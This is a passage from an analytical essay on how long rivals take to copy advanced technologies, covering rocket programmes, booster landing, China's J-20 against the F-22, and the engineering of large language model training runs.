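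Before the factory makes a valve, engineers from outside the team review the design. The valve is then tested by itself, on a shaking table and in heat and vacuum, before anyone installs it. Further tests follow on the complete stage, on the joined stages and finally in flight. If the valve sticks at any point, the team files a failure report, and somebody has to find the cause before the rocket flies. Inspectors report directly to senior officials, so that a contractor running late cannot pressure them. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, separated inspection from scheduling for the same reason.

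Even a valve needs this much paperwork because small faults in rockets can do damage far from where they start. Ranger 6, an American probe, failed as it approached the Moon because of a short circuit during launch three days earlier. A flash of burning propellant outside the rocket's first stage had short-circuited some exposed pins on a connector. The pins linked the rocket to ground equipment and had no further use in flight, but their wiring ran up to the spacecraft.

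NASA adopted much of this method for Apollo. According to a NASA review of Johnson's book (NASA, 2013), two of the agency's senior managers brought in Air Force officers, who spread the reforms through the crewed programme. Apollo employed some 300,000 people at 20,000 contractors, so it had many interfaces to control.

### How long Europe took to learn it

Systems management was a written procedure, and Americans were willing to teach it. Europe had a second space body, the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), which built scientific satellites and worked with engineers from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Johnson writes that the Americans' first letter asked the Europeans to start work at once on how their satellite would connect to its American rocket. ESRO formally began in 1964 and had a satellite in orbit in 1968, so the first successful copy of the American procedure took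 about four years.

ELDO could have learned from the same Americans in the same years as ESRO. It adopted some of their methods haphazardly, and its secretariat lacked the power to enforce them. The contrast with ESRO is good evidence that management authority mattered more than access to know-how, although ESRO had the easier task. Satellites are simpler than launchers, and NASA provided the rockets.

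Europe's launcher programme recovered once governments settled who was in charge. France and Germany abandoned the Europa 2 rocket in April 1973, according to *Europa 2* by CNES, the French space agency. In September they and their partners agreed to build a new rocket, later called Ariane. France paid most of the cost, and CNES managed the whole project with the powers that ELDO's secretariat had lacked. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight, in December 1979.

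Two of Ariane's next four launches failed, one because of unstable combustion in the first stage and the other because of a pump fault in the third. Each fault arose within a single stage, so Ariane's early problems differed in kind from most of Europa's.

Europe thus took about fifteen years from ELDO's formal start in 1964 to produce a working launcher, but only six after it gave one agency control. A complete beginner would need longer than six years. Ariane's first stage was based on that of a planned successor to Europa 2, and some of the French and German companies that had worked on Europa built parts of the new rocket. Those companies had also had ten years to learn what goes wrong when nobody can overrule a national team.

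### Saturn V and the Soviet N1

The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, did even worse than Europa, although the Soviet Union had a single government and more early success in space than any other country. The N1 was 105 metres tall and weighed 2,750 tonnes at launch. It flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed each time before the first stage had finished burning. The American Saturn V flew thirteen times from 1967 to 1973. Its first stage never failed, though engines in its upper stages shut down early on one test flight.

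The clearest technical difference was in ground testing. NASA fired every Saturn V stage on a test stand before launching it. Johnson writes that von Braun's engineers even set off small bombs in the engines' exhaust to make sure the engines would return to stable burning after a disturbance. After this much testing, NASA could risk flying all three stages together on the first launch.

Soviet engineers had no stand for the N1's complete first stage, which had 30 engines. They also could not test every engine before flight, because the valves opened with explosive charges and could not close again. The factory fired a sample from each batch and sent the others to the rocket untested, so a batch could pass even if some of its engines were defective. If one in 50 engines had a hidden defect, a set of 30 would include at least one defective engine about 45 percent of the time.

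On the first flight, the control system mistakenly shut down two engines within seconds of liftoff. Severe vibration and a fire followed, and the flight ended after little more than a minute. On the second, in July 1969, an engine's oxygen pump exploded and the control system shut down nearly all the other engines, so the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. The third, in June 1971, went out of control because the combined exhaust from its 30 engines made the rocket roll in a way its designers had not foreseen. The fourth broke up seconds before the first stage was due to finish burning, around the time some engines shut down as planned, and its builders never agreed on the cause.

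The pump explosion was a component failure, but the rolling came from the engines running together, so no test of a single engine could have shown it. Test-firing the whole stage on a stand might have revealed it, although exhaust behaves differently when air is rushing past it.

SpaceX's Falcon Heavy flew successfully on 27 engines in 2018, although the number of engines is often blamed for the N1's failure. Historians more often point to the late start, the shortage of money and the quarrels among designers. Soviet leaders did not approve a crewed landing until August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy had set the American goal, and they never gave it funds comparable to the more than $19 billion that Apollo cost up to the first landing. Sergei Korolev, the N1's chief designer, fell out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading maker of rocket engines, over which propellants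 to use, and had to turn to a bureau that specialized in aircraft engines. Korolev died in 1966, before the rocket had flown.

Late funding and divided leadership are hard to separate from the lack of testing, because a test stand for the whole first stage would have taken money and time that the programme did not have. They were probably the decisive causes of the N1's failure, which they brought about by leaving the first stage untested. It is less clear whether the Soviet Union lacked the ability to build such a rocket, because it cancelled the N1 before flying an improved version with engines that could be fired on the ground and then flown.

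### Ten years to land a booster

The most recent replication lag in rocketry is in landing the *booster*, or first stage, after it has helped send a payload into orbit. SpaceX first did this with a Falcon 9 in December 2015, on live video that its rivals could all watch. They had known for decades that a rocket could in principle land using its engines.

| Rocket and developer | Date | Result | Time since Falcon 9's landing |
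|---|---|---|---|
| New Glenn, Blue Origin (US) | November 2025 | Landed on a ship | 9 years 11 months |
| Zhuque-3, LandSpace (China) | December 2025 | Booster crashed | – |
| Long March 12A, Chinese state industry | December 2025 | Booster lost | – |
| Long March 10B, Chinese state industry | July 2026 | Caught by a net at sea | 10 years 7 months |
| Zhuque-3, second flight | August 2026 | Landed on legs, on land | 10 years 8 months |

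Landing a booster is difficult. After Zhuque-3's stages separate, about 137 seconds into the flight, the booster reorients itself, fires its engines to slow its re-entry, steers through the air as it falls, fires the engines again and deploys its legs, according to Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026). The rocket's chief commander said there was only one chance to get it right.

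A simple calculation shows how little room there is for error. A booster falling at v metres a second, which its engines slow at a steady rate a, needs a distance of

h = v² / 2a

to stop. At 300 metres a second, with a deceleration of 20 metres per second squared, that is 2,250 metres. If the engines light one second late, the booster has fallen another 300 metres and hits the ground at about 110 metres a second. The first Zhuque-3 had a worse problem. An engine failed to relight properly about three kilometres up, according to Business Standard's *China's LandSpace makes history, recovers rocket booster after launch*.

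Even so, the followers spent most of the ten-year lag getting a suitable rocket to the launch pad, and little of it learning to land. LandSpace succeeded on its second try, less than nine months after its first, and Blue Origin also succeeded on New Glenn's second flight. SpaceX first succeeded on its twentieth Falcon 9 launch, although it had not tried to land on all of them. The followers seem to have gained a great deal from knowing that the method worked and roughly how.

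Blue Origin is the most informative case because it started early and had plenty of money. Jeff Bezos founded it in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and paid for it from his Amazon fortune. It landed a smaller booster, New Shepard, a month before the first Falcon 9 landing, but New Shepard only flies straight up to the edge of space and back. Blue Origin announced New Glenn in 2016 and did not launch it until January 2025. The company already had engine restarts, landing software and money, but it still had to build a large orbital rocket with new engines. Its slow progress illustrates how spending more may not save much time.

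SpaceX could also practise landings more cheaply because it was already launching satellites for customers. Once a booster had done its part in a paid launch, the company could try to land it at little extra cost. Blue Origin had no orbital launches on which to do the same.

For China the late start matters more. LandSpace was founded only in 2015, and Chinese rocket makers had less reason than SpaceX to hurry, because reuse saves a lot of money only for a company with a lot to launch. According to LandSpace figures reported in ABC Color's *China logra su primera recuperación en tierra de la primera etapa* (2026), the first stage accounts for about 70 percent of the cost of a launch and the propellant for no more than 3 percent. But the booster must save some fuel for landing, which reduces Zhuque-3's payload from 21 tonnes to 18. Flying each booster twice would cut the cost per tonne by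 about 24 percent, and flying it ten times by about 57 percent, before the cost of inspection and repairs.

SpaceX created much of its own demand for launches with Starlink, which has more than 10,000 working satellites. China's two planned rivals, Guowang and Qianfan, had only about 200 each by August 2026. Business Standard attributes their slow growth partly to the lack of a reusable rocket. That lack and the shortage of launches have probably prolonged each other.

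All these dates mark only the first working copy. The lag in dependable operation is still growing. Falcon 9 boosters have landed more than 600 times, according to Space.com's *Touchdown! Private Chinese rocket aces landing on 2nd-ever flight*. Each recovery also gives the leader a used first stage to examine for wear, which rocket engineers in the 1960s never had. SpaceX has been examining recovered boosters for more than ten years, while LandSpace had its first one to inspect in August 2026.

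## Battleships and stealth fighters: a test of whether imitation has become harder

Soviet shipyards needed about eighteen years to match American submarine quieting, and SpaceX's rivals needed about ten to land a booster. Lags like these show no clear trend since the Second World War. Gilli and Gilli look at a longer period. As evidence that growing complexity has made imitation harder, they compare Germany's copying of the British battleship HMS *Dreadnought* before the First World War with China's attempt to copy the F-22, an American stealth fighter.

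### How complexity could slow a copier

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew even faster. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 has 1.7 million, and the newer F-35 has 5.6 million. If a 1930s aircraft had 300 components, about 45,000 pairs of them could interfere with each other. With 300,000 components there are 45 billion pairs, a million times as many. Most pairs never affect each other, so the difficulty of integration has grown far less than that.

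According to Gilli and Gilli, complexity has raised the absorptive capacity that an imitator needs. During the First World War, car makers could use their existing factories and know-how to build aircraft and tanks. Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. A car maker could not do the same with a stealth fighter, whose shape and coating reflect very little energy back to the radar. Three loose screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the effect. Car makers have no reason to work so precisely, so even an excellent car industry gives a country little help in building stealth fighters.

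Know-how has also become more tacit and is spread across more people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth fighter, while more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35. If every engineer knew an equal share, a defector would take 2 percent of the knowledge from the first team but less than 0.02 percent from the second. Even Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's most celebrated designer, believed the F-117 would never fly because its shape was so aerodynamically inefficient. It flew thanks to flight-control software that dozens of people had spent more than twenty years developing.

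An organization can also lose such knowledge. In the 1980s the United States made a material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads. When it needed more, the country spent ten years and over $90 million relearning how to make it, because nearly all the experts had left and few records survived. Better record-keeping might have prevented some of the trouble.

### Germany and the *Dreadnought*

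When Britain commissioned *Dreadnought* in 1906, the ship had as much firepower as two or three older battleships, and its steam turbines made it faster. Germany had been building modern warships for only a little over ten years, and the navy's own decisions also held it back. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, feared that costlier ships would break up the political coalition that paid for them. German yards had known about the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905. The navy also obstructed research on turbines and neglected long-range gunnery.

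Germany nevertheless caught up in three to five years. By 1910–11, even German companies without foreign partners were building modern turbines. Six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, by the count Gilli and Gilli use, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German ones hit their targets. But hit rates depend on crews as well as equipment. German shooting started very well and got worse during the day, while British shooting improved. Gilli and Gilli attribute this to better British training and experience.

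Japan allows a comparison within one country. In 1905 its fleet consisted mostly of British-made warships, but by 1912–13 it was commissioning battleships that were larger and faster than Britain's. In the 1980s and 1990s a far richer Japan, with American help, developed the F-2 fighter from the American F-16. The F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much to produce. Small orders also raise the cost of each aircraft, but Japan still gained less from imitation the second time.

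### China and the F-22

Gilli and Gilli chose China because it should have found copying easy. They reasoned that if a country with so many advantages still struggled, imitation must have become harder.

| | Germany and *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 88% (1890–1916) | 3,092% (1991–2017) |
| Military spending | Doubled | Rose about tenfold |
| Access to the leader's designs | Limited, and the navy made little use of it | About 50 terabytes of stolen data |
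| Foreign help | A British firm's turbine plant in Germany | Aircraft, engines, machinery and training from several countries |
| Result by the authors' count | Matched in 3 to 5 years | Not matched after about 20 years |

Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999. Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble the Su-27, a fighter one generation older than the F-22, and Israel provided know-how about radar and electronics.

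China's stealth fighter, the J-20, still fell short in the authors' judgement. Its canards (small wings ahead of the main ones) and parts of its sides and rear reflected too much radar energy. Its engines were a bigger weakness. Unlike the F-22, the J-20 could not *supercruise*, or fly faster than sound without afterburners, which burn fuel quickly. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft from 2010 to 2015, yet in 2015 the engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test. At one point, the engines in China's copy of the Su-27 reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 for the Russian ones.

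The evidence on electronics is thinner, because little public information existed about how well the J-20's computers combine data from its sensors. Gilli and Gilli cited reports of trouble with the aircraft's flight-control software. Since that software is easier to write, they inferred that the rest of its software was probably no better.

China also seems to have saved little money. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, though these figures imply 16 to 30 percent. Espionage can save time. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano 2019) cites a 1985 CIA assessment that stolen Western technology could shorten Soviet weapons research by up to two years for advanced projects and five years for early ones. Saving five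 years is valuable, but it is only a quarter of a twenty-year programme.

For the hardest test of their theory, Gilli and Gilli treat the United States as the imitator, because it has every relevant skill and secret. It stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and a 2017 study for the US Air Force put the cost of restarting production at $10 billion. That is a quarter of the cost of procuring 194 aircraft, and equal to about $52 million per aircraft. A restart would also need new tooling and replacements for obsolete parts, so the $10 billion covers more than lost knowledge. It is less than half of what China spent on engines in five years. The estimate is good evidence that copying is expensive even for those who know how, but weaker evidence that rivals lack the know-how.

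### Whether the two cases are comparable

Gilli and Gilli measure the two lags from different starting points. They count Germany's three to five years from the commissioning of *Dreadnought*, but China's twenty from the start of its own programme in the late 1990s, before the F-22 entered service in 2005. Counted from 2005, China's lag was fourteen years and still growing when the article appeared in 2019. Counting from the start of each country's military build-up, which for Germany was 1890, gives Germany about twenty years too, but this is unfair to Germany because it spent most of that time building an older kind of battleship. A fair comparison is probably three to five years against fourteen or more, which still supports the theory.

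Weapons now take longer to develop, even for the leader. The F-22 took about twenty years, so an equally skilled rival that started only after seeing the finished aircraft would lag by about twenty years. China took roughly as long to go from first work to a jet in service. This fits the claim that imitation no longer saves time, but it also means that a long lag does not prove a difference in ability.

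Germany also started much closer to the leader than China did. It had Krupp's steel and a chemical industry that produced better propellants for its guns. In the late 1990s, China had experience building only combat aircraft that the Soviets had designed in the 1950s and 1960s. Its enormous economic growth, which Gilli and Gilli count as an advantage, mostly reflects how poor it was in 1991.

Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, argued in The Diplomat that the two cases also differ because *Dreadnought* rearranged existing technologies, while stealth needed new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun battleship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Farley considers precision-guided weapons the closest modern equivalent to *Dreadnought*. They also combine existing technologies, and China seems to have mastered them better than stealth.

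Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day and that several of its components were new. Turbines, for example, had reached warships only in the late 1890s. The F-22 improved on the stealth of the F-117 and the engines of the F-15, so it too might count as a rearrangement. They added that their theory concerns change over 150 years, and that the growth in complexity over that period outweighs differences between types of innovation.

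This answers the point about labels better than the point about head starts. *Dreadnought* made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, so Britain lost much of its lead in ships just as Germany began to copy it. Newcomers overtook established firms in much the same way when the design of chip-making machines changed. The F-22 did not eliminate America's advantage in the same way.

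Two cases are also too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of everything else that changed between 1906 and 2005. A better test would need several imitators from each period, including some that copied simple weapons recently. Farley suggested looking at cruise and ballistic missiles, which are within reach of many industrial countries. He argued that whether a state has them, or even nuclear weapons, depends mainly on how it chooses to spend its resources. He also thought that the legal arms trade may spread technology better than hacking does.

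Michael Horowitz, whose theory of carrier adoption stresses the difficulty of reorganizing a military, had made similar arguments before he and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the 2019 journal exchange. Gilli and Gilli quote his earlier view that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. He had also warned that weapons could become more "lootable" as they drew more on commercial technology. Gilli and Gilli reply in the article that advanced weapons need skills and machinery with no commercial use. This is convincing for stealth coatings, but less so for electronics, where a large civilian industry does help imitators.

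The F-22 is also a very demanding yardstick. In a second reply in The Diplomat, Gilli and Gilli defended it by arguing that second place may count for little, because tiny defects make a stealth aircraft easier to find. Radar does not punish defects quite so harshly. The greatest range R at which a radar can detect an aircraft is

R = c · ⁴√σ

Here σ is the *radar cross-section*, a measure of how large the aircraft appears to the radar, and c depends on the radar. Suppose an ordinary fighter has 10,000 times the cross-section of the best stealth fighter, and an imperfect copy has ten times. The radar would detect the ordinary fighter ten times as far away as the best one, but the copy only 1.8 times as far. The leader would keep an important advantage, but the copy would be far better than what the rival had before.

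### The J-20 since 2019

China has built J-20s far faster since Gilli and Gilli wrote. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, traced estimates of the total from about 50 at the end of 2019 to 300 in 2025. Andreas Rupprecht, a longtime observer of Chinese military aviation, told Newdick that China had probably received about 500 by mid-2026. The US Air Force has 185 F-22s, 143 of them for combat.

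Outsiders estimate these totals largely from satellite images and from serial numbers in photographs, and their figures do not fully agree. In late 2025, *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, put production at about 120 a year and the number in service at about 300. Another year's production would bring the total to 420. To reach 500, China must have had many finished jets waiting for delivery or have increased production again. Even 420 is more than twice the size of the F-22 fleet.

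Progress on engines was slower. A J-20 prototype first flew with two WS-15s, the engines its designers had wanted from the start, on 29 June 2023, according to The Diplomat's *China’s J-20 Gets Another Upgrade* (2023). VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* reported that in 2026, after fifteen years of work, the factory was fitting them to new J-20As, an improved version of the fighter. It put the engine's thrust at 180 to 185 kilonewtons, compared with 156 for the F-22's engine. An estimate in Asia Times' *China’s J-20 to fly game-changing homemade engines* (2023) was only about 150. China has not published a figure, so the WS-15 may be much more powerful than the F-22's engine or slightly less powerful.

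High thrust would not prove that the WS-15 is durable. The Aviationist (2025) doubted that the engine matched the best Western engines in performance or turbine-blade materials. In December 2025, the Pentagon still expected Chinese engines to improve only gradually, FlightGlobal reported. The time between overhauls would be the best sign of reliability, but no reliable figure is public.

RUSI described the J-20s of 2020 as relatively immature and the J-20A as technologically mature. It also found that Chinese pilots were training more realistically, partly with the help of former Western aircrew, and that China had at least two air-to-air missiles that outrange their American and European equivalents. In May 2025 Pakistani pilots flying non-stealthy Chinese J-10 fighters used the export version of one of these missiles to shoot down at least one of India's French-made Rafales. Farley's point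 about weapons that are easier to copy matters in practice because a better missile can make up for a less stealthy aircraft.

RUSI concluded that the traditional Western advantage in the air "is no longer guaranteed in the Indo-Pacific". That judgement covers whole air forces, including their missiles, radar aircraft and numbers. Radar cross-sections are secret, so nobody outside government can say whether the J-20 is as hard to detect as the F-22. American officers have also differed. General Kenneth Wilsbach said in 2022 that the J-20 was nothing "to lose a lot of sleep over". Early in 2025, Brigadier General Doug Wickert predicted that by 2027 China would outnumber American forces in the western Pacific five to three in fighters of this generation, as Newdick reports.

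China now has a second stealth fighter, the smaller J-35. Its carrier version has entered service, according to Business Standard's *How many stealth jets does China really have?*. Two larger and more advanced designs, which Western analysts call the J-36 and J-50, have been flying since December 2024. Air Data News reports that the Pentagon expects such aircraft in service by 2035, while RUSI expects the first by 2030. The J-20's history is a reason for caution about either date, because it went from first flight to service in under six years but took about fifteen to get the engines it needed.

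Gilli and Gilli's main claim, that rivals can no longer catch up in a fraction of the leader's time, has held up well. China put its first J-20s into service in late 2016, with a test and training unit, and the first clear evidence of one in a frontline brigade appeared in 2019, according to The Diplomat's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter Today and Into the 2020s* (2019). China's first working copy thus lagged the F-22 by eleven to fourteen years, and a version with the intended WS-15 engines lagged it by about twenty-one. Nobody can yet put a date on matching the F-22's performance. But Gilli and Gilli also endorsed a forecast that Chinese engine makers were unlikely to narrow the gap soon. Four years later a J-20 was flying with two WS-15s, and the aircraft's flaws did not stop China from building hundreds.

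### What else could explain the lag

Long lags have several other possible causes, and most of them have appeared in the earlier cases.

| Rival explanation | Where it probably mattered | How well it fits the J-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little money | The Soviet N1 Moon rocket | Poorly, at least since 2010 |
| Low political priority | Soviet submarine quieting | Well during the Cold War, poorly since the 1990s |
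| Export controls | Soviet propellers | Fairly well, though Russia sold China engines |
| Little demand | Aircraft carriers, reusable rockets | Poorly |
| A leader that keeps improving | Submarines | Only partly, since F-22 production ended in 2011 |

During the Cold War, Chinese leaders paid less attention to military aviation than to missiles and warships. This choice deprived China of decades of practice and largely explains why it started so far behind. Cheung and colleagues attribute China's progress to reforms, investment, attention from national leaders and better-trained scientists, but they think foreign technology, together with a growing ability to absorb it, mattered most. Their account is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's, since foreign help can greatly speed up an industry's progress even if the industry is still years from matching the leader.

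Export controls are harder to dismiss. China could not buy the best Western fighter engines, so it had to develop its own or use less powerful Russian ones. If an American company had been allowed to sell China the F-22's engine, the J-20 might have had adequate power from the start, and the lag in overall performance would have been several years shorter. But such controls work only because the engine is hard to make, so the law and the scarcity of know-how reinforce each other.

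The F-22 case is therefore good evidence that some know-how stays scarce even when a rival has money, stolen designs and a nearly fixed target. It is less clear that this know-how is systems integration. China's longest delay was in the engine, which a fighter designer treats as a single component. Making an engine depends heavily on materials and precise manufacture, and a variation of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can matter. A rival that was excellent at fitting finished parts together could still lack the tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity this work requires.

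The canards are a better candidate. Gilli and Gilli suggest that China may have accepted them because it lacked the sensors and software to control a stealthier shape. That would be a problem of making the airframe and its electronics work together. If they are right, weak integration reduced the aircraft's stealth more than it delayed the program, because the designers chose a shape they could already fly.

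## What a frontier training run has to hold together

A frontier training run needs chips, network, software and data that all work at the same time. This makes it closer to a rocket launch than to a stealth fighter, which can enter service with weak engines and get better ones years later. But engineers can stop, repair and change a training run while it is under way.

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one such run in unusual detail. The model, Llama 3 405B, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on up to 16,384 specialized chips called GPUs. The run is old by the field's standards, and larger clusters have since brought new problems.

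### Small experiments and data

No developer can afford to try several designs at full size. Meta trained many small models and found, for each amount of compute, the best balance between the size of the model and the amount of text. It then fitted a curve

D = A · Cᵅ

where D is the best number of *tokens* (word fragments) to train on, C is the compute, and A and α are constants that Meta estimated. The final run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of these experiments. With α at 0.53, the curve pointed to a model of 402 billion weights and 16.55 trillion tokens. Over such a distance, an error of 0.03 in α would change the recommended amount of text by about a quarter. Meta could live with that, because performance changes very little near the best balance.

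Other choices do not extrapolate so well. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) compared several optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights. A new one called mano beat the standard AdamW when each step used a small batch of text. AdamW did better with batches eight times as large, although mano might have improved with new settings. Muon came first in the short test but became unstable after about 1.1 trillion tokens in a much longer run.

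The data need as much preparation as the model. A team has to filter trillions of tokens, convert them to numbers and mix the sources in chosen proportions. Microsoft AI (2026) processed every source for its model MAI-Thinking-1 in-house, tried to remove text written by other AI models, and took out material from common machine-learning databases. If test questions stay in the data, a model can score well by remembering the answers. OpenAI guards against this by testing models on its own unpublished code, according to *GPT-4.5*, a collection of quotations by Lockwood.

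Bad data rarely stops a run. Meta realized during training that some of its data was of lower quality and used less of it, but by then the model had already learned from it. To investigate this sort of problem, engineers need to be able to feed the model exactly the same text again. Foreman's team therefore fixes the version of every data file and program, and whenever it updates the software, it repeats a short test run and checks that the result matches the old one bit for bit.

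### Dividing the model among the chips

Training with a common optimizer and 32-bit numbers takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, by Foreman's figures. A model with 405 billion weights would need about 6,500 gigabytes. Each of Meta's chips held 80 gigabytes, so this would fill 81 of them, not counting the memory needed for the calculations themselves.

Meta therefore divided the work in several ways. Eight chips in one server shared the arithmetic within each layer of the model. Sixteen such groups each handled a different set of layers, passing results from one group to the next. One copy of the model thus used 128 chips, and 128 copies trained in parallel on different text. After each step, the copies combined their *gradients*, the directions in which to adjust the weights. For very long texts, Meta also divided the text itself among chips.

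How a team divides the model among chips determines what the team needs from the network. Chips that share a layer exchange results constantly, so they have to be close together, while chips running separate copies of the model can be farther apart. Meta later built a cluster of about 100,000 chips across several buildings. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that the delay between buildings was 30 times as long as within a rack.

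The hardware also affected the model's design. The chips running Llama 3's first layers needed extra memory, and those running its last layers had extra calculations to do, so Meta removed one layer from each end of the model. Even after careful tuning, the chips did useful arithmetic at only 38 to 43 percent of their theoretical maximum speed.

One slow chip can delay thousands of others. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that competing programs and network trouble slowed training by about 35 percent on average. The slow chip is hard to spot because all the others slow down with it. Salpekar and colleagues look for the chip that spends the least time in each exchange, because the slow chip arrives last and doesn't have to wait for the others.

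Number formats can also cause errors. To save time and memory, chips do much of their work in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If a chip repeatedly adds 1 to a running total in this format, the total stops at 256, because the chip rounds 257 back down. Meta added up its gradients in 32 bits for this reason. It found several numerical errors by training with the work divided in different ways and comparing the results, which should have been nearly the same.

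Foreman's team had trained models with 2 and 20 billion weights with little numerical trouble. When it tried 80 billion, three different optimizers failed within the first 14 steps. The gradients became infinite one step before the model's measured error did, and until then the error had looked normal. Because all three failed in much the same way, Foreman blamed the 16-bit format at that model size rather than the settings of any one optimizer. The suggested remedy was to start with smaller adjustments and cap large gradients.

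### How often to save

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every 3.1 hours. Averaged over all the chips, that is one interruption per chip every nearly six years. But the chips work in step, so one failure can stop them all. By the compounding formula, the chance of getting through 54 days without an interruption is about one in 10¹⁸².

Developers therefore save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights and everything else needed to resume. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after a crash. If saving takes time s, and failures come on average every M, the best interval T is approximately

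T = √(2sM)

If a run saves a checkpoint every T hours and each save takes s hours, saving takes up a share s/T of the run. If failures come M hours apart on average, each falls on average halfway between two checkpoints, so repeated work takes up a share T/(2M). The total is smallest, at √(2s/M), when the two shares are equal, which is the balance Foreman recommends.

After a failure, the software also has to restart the job. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting how long training will take, gives an average restart time of 307 seconds for a whole job. The table applies these figures to Llama 3's failure rate per chip.

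| | 16,384 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between failures | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Best interval if saving takes one minute | 19 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 10% | 26% |
| The same if saving takes one second | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Further loss if each restart takes 307 seconds | 3% | 17% |

The rule is only approximate when losses are as large as 26 percent. Still, fast saving clearly solves most of the checkpoint problem, and at 100,000 chips restarts then account for more of the loss than checkpoints do.

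Saving checkpoints faster can cause failures of its own. A checkpoint of Foreman's 20-billion-weight model takes up 232 gigabytes, and writing it stalled training for about 24 seconds. The team cut the stall to about five seconds by copying the data into ordinary memory and writing it to disk in the background. But the first version of the background writing competed with training for the network and crashed the whole job.

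### Effective training time in recent runs

*Effective training time* is the share of a run's elapsed time in which the model makes progress that is kept. For Llama 3 it was over 90 percent. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and software handled the other interruptions.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has done better on a smaller cluster. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 97 percent over three months on 9,600 chips. The system saves a checkpoint at every step, with less than 1 percent overhead, and keeps spare machines ready. When it cannot identify the faulty machine, it removes the whole group of suspected machines and resumes training. Six or seven of the eight machines in such a group may be healthy, but removing them wastes less computing time than leaving nearly 10,000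 chips idle during a search.

Meta reached an effective training time of 95 to 97 percent on a job with about 32,000 chips. For 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes, shorter than the 30 minutes that Llama 3's failure rate implies. A full restart took up to 10 minutes, even after a lot of work to shorten it. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 useful minutes out of every 18, an effective training time of 44 percent before counting any repeated work.

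Their solution was to divide the cluster into 12 groups, each training its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the other 11 soon carry on. Suppose everything stops for 3 minutes, 11 groups work for 7, and all 12 work for the remaining 8. The effective training time is then

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

This figure is a projection. In the one full-scale test, training stalled for about three minutes when a group failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined, which would give about 72 percent. The pause triggered equipment meant to prevent sudden changes in power use, which accounted for 45 seconds of the delay. A software bug accounted for another 45. The team found fixes for both but had not yet repeated the test with 100,000 chips.

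Comparing failure rates per chip gives some idea of how much Meta has learned. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports over 40 interruptions in two weeks for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model.

| Meta job | Chips | Interruptions per 1,000 chips per day |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 0.5 |
| Later recurring job | About 32,000 | 0.3 |
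| Estimate for the largest cluster | About 100,000 | 0.8 |

Those two weeks may have been unusually bad for OPT-175B, which also ran on an older type of chip. Even so, a drop of about 90% in the rate over the first three jobs is hard to explain without learning. The rate then rises at the largest scale. Salpekar and colleagues do not explain the rise, and they describe the 18-minute figure as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. The rise may come from new equipment spread over several buildings. If so, experience at one scale carries over only partly to the next, as Lockheed's did from one version of the TriStar to another.

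Engineers also have little basis for choosing among the methods for surviving failures. According to *FailBench* (2026), nobody had published a comparison of them on the same cluster with the same faults. The only evidence for still larger clusters comes from simulations. *SPARe* (2026) simulated 600,000 chips and found that combining checkpoints with some overlapping work between chips shortened training by 40 to 50 percent compared with simpler methods.

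### Faults that do not stop the run

When a chip dies, the job stops or an error message appears, and software can usually replace the machine and restart the job. Other faults are silent, and the run continues with wrong numbers or hangs without an error message.

In ByteDance's system, it took 93 seconds on average to get past a common type of chip error, but 71 minutes when the model's error measure became "not a number", the computer's marker for an impossible result. Bad data, a programming mistake or a defective chip can all cause this. Even an error message may not identify the cause. In one month, ByteDance's larger jobs had 62 cases in which a program tried to use memory it was not allowed to access. The engineers' own code caused 41 of them, and the infrastructure caused the other 21.

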